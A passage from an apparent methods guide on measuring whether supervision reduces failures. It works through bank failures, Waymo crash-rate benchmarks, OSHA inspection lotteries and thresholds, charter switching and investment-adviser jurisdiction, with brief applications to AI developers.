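Five US banks failed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic. The table compares 2023 with 2010, when more banks failed than in any other year since 2005. The counts and dollar amounts come from *Statistics At A Glance*, published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each percentage is a share of all insured banks, or of their total assets, at the end of the previous year.

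| | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed banks | 157 | 5 |
| Share of all insured banks | 1.96% | 0.11% |
| Assets of failed banks | $92 billion | $553 billion |
| Share of all insured banks' assets | 0.70% | 2.34% |
| Estimated loss to the insurance fund | $15.4 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Loss as a share of all insured banks' assets | 0.12% | 0.08% |

Measured by number of banks, the failure rate in 2010 was 18 times the rate in 2023. The 2023 rate was more than three times the 2010 rate when measured by assets, because the average failed bank had $111 billion in assets in 2023, compared with $0.6 billion in 2010. Relative to the size of the banking system, the 2010 failures still cost the insurance fund more, because it lost about 17 cents per dollar of failed assets in 2010 and about 3 cents in 2023.

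The first rate is the right one for judging whether examiners keep a typical bank from failing. By that measure, 2023 was an ordinary year, with one more failure than 2019 or 2020. Assets are more informative about the stability of the whole system. Regulators feared that the first two large failures would spread to other mid-sized banks and took emergency measures over a single weekend to prevent it. A count of five failed banks doesn't reflect that danger. Neither assets nor the fund's losses include the harm to shareholders or the wider economy.

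Dividing the assets of failed banks by the assets of all banks in the same period corrects for growth in bank size. Tarullo notes that the three large banks were the second, third and fourth largest failures in US history in dollar terms, but that this is a bit misleading because large banks have grown so much. At the end of 2022, the three were only the 14th, 16th and 29th largest banks in the country.

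Weighting failures by size doesn't correct for rescues. In 2009, 140 banks with assets of $170 billion failed, or 1.2% of the system's assets, which looks milder than 2023. But the FDIC also lists eight institutions with assets of $1.9 trillion that received assistance and stayed open. Including them raises the 2009 figure to 15.1%. What counts as a failure matters far more when failures are weighted by size, because a few large firms can outweigh all the rest.

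It also makes the rate vary widely from year to year. No insured bank failed in 2021 or 2022, so a study that ended in 2022 would have missed the largest failures by assets since the financial crisis. These figures can't provide a rate ratio for supervision in any case, since every insured bank has a supervisor.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for self-driving cars. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The comparison is a good example of the work needed to make two rates comparable, although it isn't between supervised and unsupervised firms.

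| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, to match its own figures. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.

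The human benchmark for injury crashes depends heavily on location, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo had used the Phoenix figure everywhere, its advantage over human drivers would have shrunk from 82% to 66%.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. US law requires Waymo to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If we undo this correction by multiplying the benchmark by 0.68, the benchmark falls to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

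The numerator and denominator must also refer to the same vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the human total includes both cars' miles, but when a Waymo hits a human driver, Waymo's total includes only its own car's miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look about 1.8 times worse than it should.

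Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the result by removing minor crashes from the self-driving record instead of adding unreported crashes to the human one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) kept a crash only if at least two of the three agreed that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

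The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% lower rate of injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes, but part of the gap may come from how they account for location. The IIHS study used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo's method gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive.

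IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo. Other robotaxi companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that researchers can't compare companies without that denominator. Researchers can partly make up for this by studying the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. This can show that a company has a small share of its crashes at intersections, for example, but not whether it has few crashes overall.

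### What critics say about the comparison

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), several researchers object to the per-mile figures. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan says it is unfair to compare Waymo's driving, mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, with human driving in general. The benchmark excludes freeways, which addresses much of this objection, but it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

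Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that Waymo's cars run empty much of the time, when no occupant can be hurt. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile in California. If only passenger miles counted as exposure, Waymo's injury rate would be 1.71 times as high, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to about 70%. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's advantage in airbag deployments is also 82%, so empty cars can't account for most of its advantage in injuries.

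Deaths per mile are harder to interpret. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared Waymo's record at the time, two fatal crashes in 127 million miles (one per 64 million), with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that this mixes units, because the first figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes and the second counts deaths. Human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so on the same measure Waymo looks slightly better, though two crashes are too few to settle the matter.

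People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. A report from Hunter College and the non-profit Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and found that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes was 1.5 times as high, based on 3 Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 in the city's fleet. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes one of the three, in which a speeding Tesla hit a car that then bumped an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen's (2026) *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still calls for a comparison with professional drivers. That comparison is reasonable if robotaxis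 mainly replace taxis, but Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to make it.

Koopman would prefer deaths per head of population, because cheap or pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car. This measures the safety of a whole city rather than of each mile driven. On Waymo's figures, the total number of injury crashes would fall as long as each robotaxi mile replaced at least 0.18 miles of human driving. A robotaxi trip that replaced a train journey would add to the total.

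Liu and Koopman also object to adding up miles driven by different versions of the software. Koopman wants companies to reset the count after each major update, since a bad one could make every car dangerous at once. Waymo answers that smaller samples would make differences harder to detect, and that it tests each release separately before using it. Both points apply to AI models in general. Pooling versions assumes the old model's record is evidence about the new one, while resetting the count with each release may leave too little exposure to measure a failure rate before the next release.

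## Which firms are covered, and why they differ from the rest

Even with complete records and a sensible denominator, a comparison can go wrong because the supervised firms were never like the others. Coverage, meaning which firms and activities a regime applies to, depends on a rule, and most rules pick out firms that are unusually large, dangerous or careful. Selection is the term for the differences that come from how firms were chosen and not from supervision. It multiplies the result:

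observed rate ratio = effect of supervision × selection ratio

The effect of supervision is the supervised firms' failure rate divided by the rate they would have had without it. The selection ratio is that hypothetical rate divided by the comparison group's rate. Suppose supervision halves failures, but the supervised firms would otherwise have failed 2.4 times as often as the comparison group. Their observed failure rate is then 0.5 × 2.4, or 1.2, times the comparison group's, so supervision looks harmful. If supervision did nothing and the selection ratio were 0.5, supervision would look very effective. Nobody can observe the selection ratio directly, but the rule that determines which firms are covered often indicates whether it is above or below 1.

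### Size thresholds

The thresholds that Wills and Thomas propose would cover the developers with the most capable models. These models can do more damage, which suggests a selection ratio above 1 for severe failures, unless larger safety teams make up for it.

A threshold also makes it misleading to compare a developer's incidents before and after supervision. A developer crosses the threshold by training a more powerful model than before, so supervision starts just as the product becomes more dangerous. If incidents then rise, the comparison would make supervision look responsible for the new model's effect. Developers just below the threshold are closest in size and would otherwise be the natural comparison group, but some may have deliberately stayed there to hide problems from the supervisor.

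### Firms with bad records

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. The agency surveyed workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017, *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*). Each year, its main target list contained the roughly 3,500 of these workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier.

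A list of firms picked after an unusually bad year includes both dangerous workplaces and unlucky ones. The unlucky ones will probably improve the next year whatever the inspectors do, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose 100 firms are identical and each averages 2 incidents a year. If incidents happen independently, the chance that a firm has k of them in a year is e^(−2) × 2^k ÷ k!, which gives these expected numbers:

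| Incidents in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 13.5 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The supervisor takes on every firm with 4 or more incidents. About 14 firms qualify, and they average 4.5 incidents each. Since they are no different from the rest, they average about 2 the next year, a fall of 56%, even if supervision has no effect. If supervision prevented a quarter of incidents, they would average 1.5, a fall of 67%.

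Comparing the supervised firms with the other 86 makes the error worse. Those 86 averaged 1.6 incidents in the first year, because the rule had removed the unlucky firms, and rose to 2 in the second. The comparison adds this rise to the supervised firms' fall, which makes useless supervision seem to have prevented almost 3 incidents per firm.

Real firms do differ, so they regress only part of the way. If the average and spread of incidents stay the same from year to year, the best straight-line prediction is:

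expected next year = industry average + r × (this year − industry average)

Here r is the correlation between firms' figures in successive years. It is 0 for the identical firms, and Johnson and colleagues report 0.55 for workplaces that were ever on OSHA's lists. Suppose the industry average is 2, and in the first year the chosen firms averaged 4.5 and the others 1.6. If r is 0.55 and supervision has no effect, the chosen firms fall to 3.4 in the second year and the others rise to 1.8. Comparing the chosen firms with their own past then makes supervision look like it reduced their rate by 25%, while comparing them with the other firms in the second year gives a rate ratio of 1.9, which makes supervision look harmful.

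A programme in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, shows how large regression to the mean can be. It penalises hospitals if more patients than expected return within 30 days. Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues, in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019), studied 3,258 hospitals. Among those with too many returning heart failure patients, the ratio of actual to expected returns fell from 1.086 to 1.038 over three years. Among hospitals selected in the same way from a period before the programme, it fell from 1.089 to 1.044. Across the three conditions studied, regression to the mean explained 74% to 87% of the improvement at penalised hospitals. The programme may still have had some effect. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found that larger incentives went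 with more improvement, though the link was much weaker after adjusting for regression to the mean.

Regulators often publish such figures without the adjustment. The US mine safety agency screens for mines with a pattern of serious violations. In 2016 the US Department of Labor's *No mines eligible for a Pattern of Violations, MSHA screening shows* credited the policy with a 55% fall in lost-time injuries at mines that had gone through the process. It gave no figure for similar mines that had not, and the identical firms above improved about as much without any help. A whole industry's accident rate can also regress toward its average. In January 2025 the US Department of Labor cited a 30% fall in fatal mining accidents in 2024 when arguing for enforcement, but 2023 had been unusually bad.

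Luck explains only some of the improvement after a bad year. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989), a study of 6,842 manufacturing plants, found that injury rates tend to correct themselves over a few years and interprets this as a sign of how managers behave. If an accident frightens a manager into fixing a machine, the improvement is real, but the supervisor didn't cause it.

Taking the baseline failure rate from a year that wasn't used to choose the firms removes much of the bias. Randomly choosing which firms on a target list to inspect works even better, because the inspected and uninspected firms then regress toward the mean equally, on average.

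### Voluntary members

OSHA also runs Voluntary Protection Programs for workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Members accept periodic reviews and are exempt from routine inspections. According to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, non-construction members had an injury rate 53% below the average for their industries in 2021 and "avoided" an estimated 4,035 injuries.

That estimate assumes a selection ratio of 1, but the admission rules make a lower one almost certain. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) explains that a workplace can join only if its injury rate is low for its industry, and that OSHA must ask it to withdraw if it stops meeting the requirements. Members would therefore have low injury rates even if the programme did nothing. GAO also found that OSHA had never assessed whether membership reduced injuries. A study that OSHA commissioned from consultants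 was too flawed to show whether it did, partly because few sites responded.

However, voluntary members aren't always the careful firms. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, cites research on Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, which found that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry later added outside verification and discipline, and further research suggested that this helped. One explanation is that membership nobody checks appeals most to firms with a poor reputation. The analyst therefore has to look at what a programme requires and whether anyone enforces it before guessing the direction of the bias.

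### Firms that choose their supervisor

US banks can choose between supervisors. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The OCC and most states charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they have a reason to attract and keep banks.

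If riskier banks move to a lenient supervisor, the failure rate among the strict supervisor's banks falls even though the strict supervisor has prevented no failures. Colonial Bank left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, while the OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank's rating, and failed in 2009. If each failure is attributed to whoever supervised the bank when it failed, Colonial's is attributed to its new supervisors, although the OCC had supervised it for most of the previous six years.

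Comparing banks with equal ratings may not remove selection, because a change of supervisor can change the rating. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, looked at national banks with a mediocre rating of 3. About a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched. The new supervisors may have accepted only banks that were already improving, so Rezende used differences in fees, which push some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their safety. He found that switching almost guaranteed a good rating, though this estimate also relies on the statistical form of the model.

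Among banks with equal ratings, those that had switched charters in the previous four years were 173% more likely to fail (0.74% a year against 0.27%). Without the adjustment for ratings, the difference was not statistically significant. A good rating from a new supervisor therefore seems to be a weaker sign of safety than the same rating from a supervisor the bank has kept. Rezende stresses that this does not prove that switching causes failure.

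Banks also switch charters for reasons other than leniency. More are considering a switch in 2026, and a lawyer interviewed in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026) attributes this to plans for growth.

### Firms that leave the record

Survivor bias arises when an analyst follows only the firms that remain. Suppose a supervisor oversees 20 firms that have a total of 60 incidents a year, and revokes the licences of the five worst, which account for 30 of those incidents. The average falls from 3 incidents per firm to 2, even though none of the remaining 15 has become safer. Closing the five may still have done some good, if nobody else took over their business and ran it just as dangerously.

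According to *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a presentation on US bank failures, closures almost never surprise the supervisor. A supervisor that closes weak banks early has a high failure rate in the first year and a very low one afterwards, because only strong banks are left. Mergers can hide failures altogether, since the owners of a weak bank may sell it before it collapses.

The remedy is to fix the membership of each group at the start and find out what happened to every firm that left. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) does this for people who sell investments. Between 2012 and 2022, 456,906 people gave up their registration with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and did not register with it again. About 26.5% of them were still registered with another financial regulator, although earlier researchers had commonly assumed that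 such people left the financial industry.

### Firms outside the regime

Supervision can also change the unsupervised firms used for comparison. They may copy safer practices or fear that they will be supervised next. They may also take on risky business that leaves supervised firms.

Suppose supervised and unsupervised firms each handle 100 million tasks and would each have 10 incidents without supervision. In the first case, supervision prevents 4 incidents at supervised firms, and unsupervised firms copy enough of the new practices to prevent 2. In the second, supervised firms drop the riskiest tasks, and their customers take those tasks to unsupervised firms. These tasks are too few to affect exposure much, but they still cause 4 incidents.

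| | Supervised firms' incidents | Other firms' incidents | Rate ratio | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Other firms copy better practice | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 14 |
| Risky work moves to other firms | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 20 |

The rate ratio looks best where supervision prevented nothing, and only the industry total shows this. If the other firms handled the risky work less carefully, the total would rise above 20 and the ratio would look even better. The total can't replace the ratio, because it also changes with the economy and technology, and there is no second industry to show what would have happened without supervision. The total should also include failures wherever the work might move, including other countries. Koonin warns that AI companies could move abroad, which would be this kind of displacement.

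The clearest evidence that better practice spreads comes from within firms. Johnson and colleagues estimated the effects of inspections using OSHA's random selection of workplaces from its target lists between 2001 and 2010. One inspection reduced the rate of injuries that kept people off work by 2.2% at the same company's other sites over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region. An analyst who used these sites as a comparison group would underestimate the benefit of inspection. The estimates for other companies nearby also showed small declines, but none was statistically significant. The 1989 study of manufacturing plants did find that accidents were affected by the likelihood of inspection as well as by inspections themselves. It predicted 2% fewer accidents for every 10% increase in inspections that led to penalties.

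FINRA is a good example of displacement. In 2018 and 2019 it proposed rules that would make brokers with a history of misconduct costly to employ. Honigsberg and colleagues compared the brokers targeted by the rules with similar brokers at the same firm and in the same county who were not targeted. The proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's regime, but 98% of those who left are registered with state regulators to sell insurance.

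Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92% have a licence to sell annuities, which are often effectively investments, while fewer than 15% can sell products such as home insurance. Those with a history of misconduct also continued to have higher rates of misconduct in their new field. FINRA's figures would improve as these people left, even if their customers were no safer. Brokers were more likely to make this move in states with lenient insurance regulators.

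### A test with 1,015 new banks

In *Recent De Novo Bank Failures*, OCC economist Whalen (2012) tested whether the choice of supervisor predicts failure. The study followed 1,015 US banks that opened between mid-1996 and early 2003, quarter by quarter, until they disappeared or June 2010 arrived. By then, 59 had failed and 356 had merged into other banks.

| Supervisory history | Banks | Failed | Merged |
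|---|---|---|---|
| National charter throughout | 217 | 8 (3.7%) | 94 (43%) |
| National, then state charter | 32 | 5 (15.6%) | 7 (22%) |
| State charter, same federal supervisor | 723 | 42 (5.8%) | 237 (33%) |
| State charter, changed federal supervisor | 36 | 4 (11.1%) | 14 (39%) |
| State, then national charter | 7 | 0 | 4 (57%) |

The result depends on how one classifies the banks that switched charters. By first charter, 5.2% of national banks and 6.0% of state banks failed, a ratio of 0.87. By charter at the time of failure, the figures are 3.6% and 6.4%, and the ratio falls to 0.55. Both calculations use the same banks, but the second counts the five that failed after leaving the OCC as state bank failures. Neither difference is statistically significant.

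Whalen then used a competing-risk model, which treats merger as a separate outcome that prevents anyone from observing a later failure. Each quarter a bank survives, merges or fails, with

probability of failure = e^F ÷ (1 + e^M + e^F)

F and M, the scores for failure and merger, are each a weighted sum of characteristics such as the bank's capital, construction lending and bad loans, and income growth in its local market. Whalen added the bank's first charter and any change of supervisor, and counted a bank as having switched only in the quarters after the switch.

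Having a national charter from the start and keeping it made no significant difference to whether a bank failed. But the weight for moving from a national to a state charter was 1.74, which multiplies the odds of failing rather than surviving in a given quarter by e^1.74, or 5.7 (95% interval 1.7 to 19). For state banks that changed only their federal supervisor, the odds were multiplied by 4.8 (1.6 to 14).

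These results fit the theory that risky banks look for lenient supervisors, but they fit other explanations too. Whalen suggests that a struggling bank may switch to save on fees, or that switching may reflect poor management or a new strategy. State charters also often allowed larger loans to a single borrower, which can concentrate risk. The study therefore shows that banks that switch differ from other banks, but not that their new supervisors made them fail.

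It also does not show that the OCC and the other supervisors are equally good. The multiple for a national charter is 1.2, with an interval from about 0.5 to 3.3, so the data are compatible with either group failing much more often. The model also adjusts for capital and loans about a year earlier. Examiners try to influence both, so the adjustment may remove part of any benefit of better supervision.

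The model also doesn't show which merged banks would have failed without the merger. Unprofitable banks and those with more construction lending were more likely to merge. If one in ten of the merged banks would otherwise have failed, the ratio between national and state banks that never switched would rise from 0.63 to 0.88. Some mergers only combined banks with the same owner, so the true share that would have failed is hard to estimate.

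The study can't measure the effect of supervision itself because its sample includes no unsupervised banks. It covers only young banks, and most of the failures among them came in a single crisis. Its author worked for one of the supervisors being compared, an agency that gets almost all its budget from fees paid by national banks.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Coverage rule.** Find out how firms came under supervision and whether the rule favours safe firms or dangerous ones. A low failure rate means little if firms needed one to join.
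- **Baseline year.** Check whether the "before" figure comes from the bad year that got the firms chosen, and look for the change at equally bad firms that the supervisor left alone.
- **Missing firms.** Add up the firms at the start and the end. If the numbers differ, look for what happened to those that closed, merged or switched, and which group their failures count against.
- **Adjustments.** Be wary if the analyst adjusted for something the supervisor can change, such as a rating.
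- **Firms outside.** Ask whether the comparison group could have copied the supervised firms or taken over their riskiest work. Look for an industry-wide total alongside the rate ratio.
- **Publisher.** See whether the organisation that published the comparison also runs the regime.

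## Study designs that isolate the effect of supervision

To remove selection from a comparison, an analyst needs some firms to have come under supervision for a reason unrelated to their safety, such as a lottery, a rule in a statute or a foreign government's refusal to admit inspectors. A lottery makes the selection ratio 1 on average. Weaker designs estimate the ratio from earlier data or adjust for visible differences between firms, and each relies on an assumption that the analyst can only partly check. The designs below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

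### Random inspection

When a lottery decides which firms get an inspection, the inspected firms differ from the others only by chance. Recessions and new technology affect both groups equally. The main assumption is that the comparison firms entered the lottery and lost. An analyst can check this by comparing the two groups' failure rates before the inspections, when they should have been similar.

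Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms, each matched to an inspected firm in the same industry and region with as close a number of employees as possible. Besides the 9.4% fall in injuries mentioned earlier, they found a 26% fall in the cost of injuries, also measured from workers' compensation claims.

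Neither estimate is precise. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the published 95% intervals range from a 2% to a 16% fall in injuries and from an 8% to a 40% fall in cost. If both estimates are right, the average injury also became about 18% cheaper, perhaps because inspections are best at preventing serious injuries. But a few expensive claims can change the total cost a great deal, so this is uncertain.

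The researchers also looked for harm to the firms. In his testimony, Levine put the effect on employment at +2.7%, with an interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, which makes large job losses unlikely. The estimate for sales was close to zero, but with an interval from −8.4% to 8.8%, so sales could have fallen substantially. Compensation claims averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26% reduction would save about $6,600. Arnold Ventures puts the cost to OSHA of one inspection in a similar federal programme at about $3,400, not counting what firms spend to fix hazards.

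The US Department of Labor classed Levine and colleagues' study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence "moderate", although Levine told Congress that it was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had chosen but not which others had entered it, so they drew the comparison group from all uninspected firms. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms that the lottery had chosen, and some of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The study would understate the benefit of inspection if inspectors tended to skip firms that were already becoming safer, and overstate it if they tended to skip firms that were getting worse. The department still concluded that inspections probably caused at least part of the fall in injuries, because the two groups had similar injury rates and trends beforehand.

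OSHA's federal programme for workplaces with high injury rates allowed a cleaner test. Each local office entered how many workplaces on its list it could visit, and OSHA's software picked that many at random. Researchers had the lists, so they could compare the workplaces that were picked with those that were not. To avoid choosing a method because it gave the answer they wanted, they first tested their methods on 500 simulated lotteries in which the true effect was zero, and published their plan in advance.

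The 3% fall in serious injuries mentioned earlier is the effect of being chosen, not of an inspection. According to Arnold Ventures, only about 80% of the 13,251 workplaces' chosen group had an inspection within four years, while 24% of the comparison group had one in a later year. A simple correction is:

effect of an inspection ≈ effect of being chosen ÷ (share of chosen firms inspected − share of other firms inspected)

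Ignoring the comparison group's inspections gives an estimate of 3% ÷ 0.80, or about 4%. Allowing for them gives 3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%, though this is rough because those inspections came later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) follows workplaces for five years and estimates the effect at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Even with a lottery, the estimate depends on the follow-up period and on how the analyst handles firms that did not stay in their assigned group.

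Inspections can also bias a comparison based on a lottery if they change how likely workplaces are to drop out of the data. In the federal data, 15% of workplaces had no later injury reports, but Johnson and colleagues found that being chosen for inspection changed the chance of having such reports by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Just above and just below a threshold

Many regimes cover only firms above a cutoff. A firm just above it is usually much like a firm just below, so if the failure rate jumps at the cutoff, supervision is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, fits a line to the firms on each side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of supervision without making it certain, the analyst divides one jump by the other:

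effect of supervision = jump in the failure rate ÷ jump in the share of firms supervised

OSHA's target lists had such cutoffs. A workplace made the main list for 2008 if, in 2006, it had at least 9 injuries per 100 full-time workers that kept people off work, or at least 11 that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Johnson and colleagues found that workplaces just above the main cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely than those just below it to have an inspection that year or the next. The following year, they had 6.7% fewer serious injuries. Dividing 6.7% by 0.31 gives a fall of about 22% per inspection.

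That estimate is more than twice the 9% fall from the lottery. The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference: the threshold estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and it covers only the first year. The difference could also be due to chance, since the standard error implies an interval from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 3%, and a 9% fall is well within it. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) used the same cutoff and found effects of a similar size.

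Comparing firms just above and just below a size threshold for supervision fails to isolate its effect if firms can choose which side they are on. Suppose 100 firms are close to the threshold, 40 of them risky firms with 2 incidents a year and 60 careful firms with 1. If they were spread evenly, each side would have 20 risky and 30 careful firms, and would average 1.4 incidents per firm. If the 20 risky firms above the threshold then shrank slightly to escape supervision, the average would fall to 1 above the threshold and rise to about 1.6 below it, even if supervision prevented no incidents.

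| | Firms | Incidents | Incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below | 70 | 110 | 1.57 |
| Just above | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |

The ratio is 0.64, so supervision seems to prevent more than a third of incidents even though it has prevented none. Bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the cutoff, would suggest that firms were aiming to stay under it. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Li and Singleton found bunching at OSHA's cutoffs. Firms would have struggled to aim for these cutoffs anyway, because OSHA used injury rates from two years earlier and usually changed the cutoffs each year.

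A fixed threshold of computing power would be much easier to stay just below, since a developer can choose when to stop training. If firms do bunch below the threshold, the analyst can group them by their size before the government announced it. This avoids the bias from bunching but leaves fewer supervised firms in the upper group, so the analyst has to divide the difference in failure rates by the smaller jump in the share of firms supervised, as above.

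### Changed coverage

Sometimes a law moves firms into or out of a supervisor's reach for reasons unrelated to their safety. Such an event is a natural experiment, and banking has several, discussed later. The analyst compares the change in the affected firms' failure rate with the change in other firms' over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. For rates, it is a ratio of ratios:

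effect = (supervised rate after ÷ supervised rate before) ÷ (comparison rate after ÷ comparison rate before)

"Supervised" firms are those that come under supervision between the two periods. Suppose their incidents fall by half, while the comparison group's fall by a fifth.

| Incidents per 100 million tasks | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised firms | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
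| Comparison group | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The estimated effect is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, a 37.5% reduction. A before-and-after comparison alone would give 50%, and comparing the two groups only in the second period would give 6%. The formula works because the ratio between the groups before supervision, 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, estimates the selection ratio. Dividing the later ratio by 1.5 removes the effect of selection, as long as selection has not changed. It also removes the effect of any difference in detection rates between the groups, as long as supervision doesn't change that difference.

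This protection makes the estimate less precise, because luck affects all four counts. If each group handled a billion tasks in each period, the counts would be 60, 30, 40 and 32. The factor for the 95% interval is then e^(1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/30 + 1/40 + 1/32)), or about 1.9, and the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.18. Because that interval includes 1, even 162 incidents would not be enough to tell whether supervision helped.

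This design assumes that without supervision both groups' failure rates would have changed by the same percentage, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. The analyst can check this by applying the formula to two periods before supervision began, where the result should be close to 1 if the trends were parallel. If there were few failures, though, this check will detect only large differences in trend.

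Many studies subtract rates instead of dividing them, which assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without supervision. The choice of method can reverse the result. If the supervised group's rate falls from 8 to 5 while the comparison group's falls from 4 to 2, the drops are 3 and 2, which suggests that supervision prevented 1 incident. But the ratio of ratios is (5 ÷ 8) ÷ (2 ÷ 4), or 1.25, which suggests that supervision increased incidents by a quarter. Choosing a comparison group with a similar starting rate avoids most of this problem.

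#### Investment advisers after the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, moved investment advisory firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators, starting in January 2012. Their legal duties to clients stayed the same. Congress made the change to free the SEC to oversee hedge funds and other private funds, and the $100 million threshold came from a 1996 law, so neither the change nor the threshold had much to do with how these advisers behaved.

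*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared 2,089 firms that moved out of SEC oversight with 4,683 that stayed, all managing less than $1 billion. For advisers at the firms that moved, the chance of a client complaint in a given year rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to advisers at the firms that stayed, or 30–40% of the average rate of 1.07%. When the analysis tracks the same advisers over time, the confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3% to 52% of the average rate.

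Complaints alleging at least $100,000 in damages rose by 55% of their average rate, and complaints about breaches of the duty to put clients first rose by about 30%. Complaints alleging fraud showed no significant change. The researchers think advisers mostly became less careful about their clients' interests, and they saw less sign of an increase in outright crime.

Complaint rates in the two groups moved together before 2012 and separated afterwards. Similar-sized firms in New York and Wyoming make an unusually good second comparison group because they stayed with the SEC. They stayed because New York did not examine advisers and Wyoming had no system for regulating them. Using only these firms for comparison gave much the same result. Firms that later grew large enough to return to the SEC had fewer complaints after the move.

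The study estimates the effect by subtracting the change in complaint rates among advisers who did not move from the change among those who did. Complaint rates were falling across the whole sample, from 1.69% of advisers in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014. If the advisers who moved had started from a lower rate, an equal percentage fall in both groups would have been a smaller fall in percentage points for them, and so would have looked like a relative increase. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers found an effect of similar size when they matched advisers with similar complaint histories.

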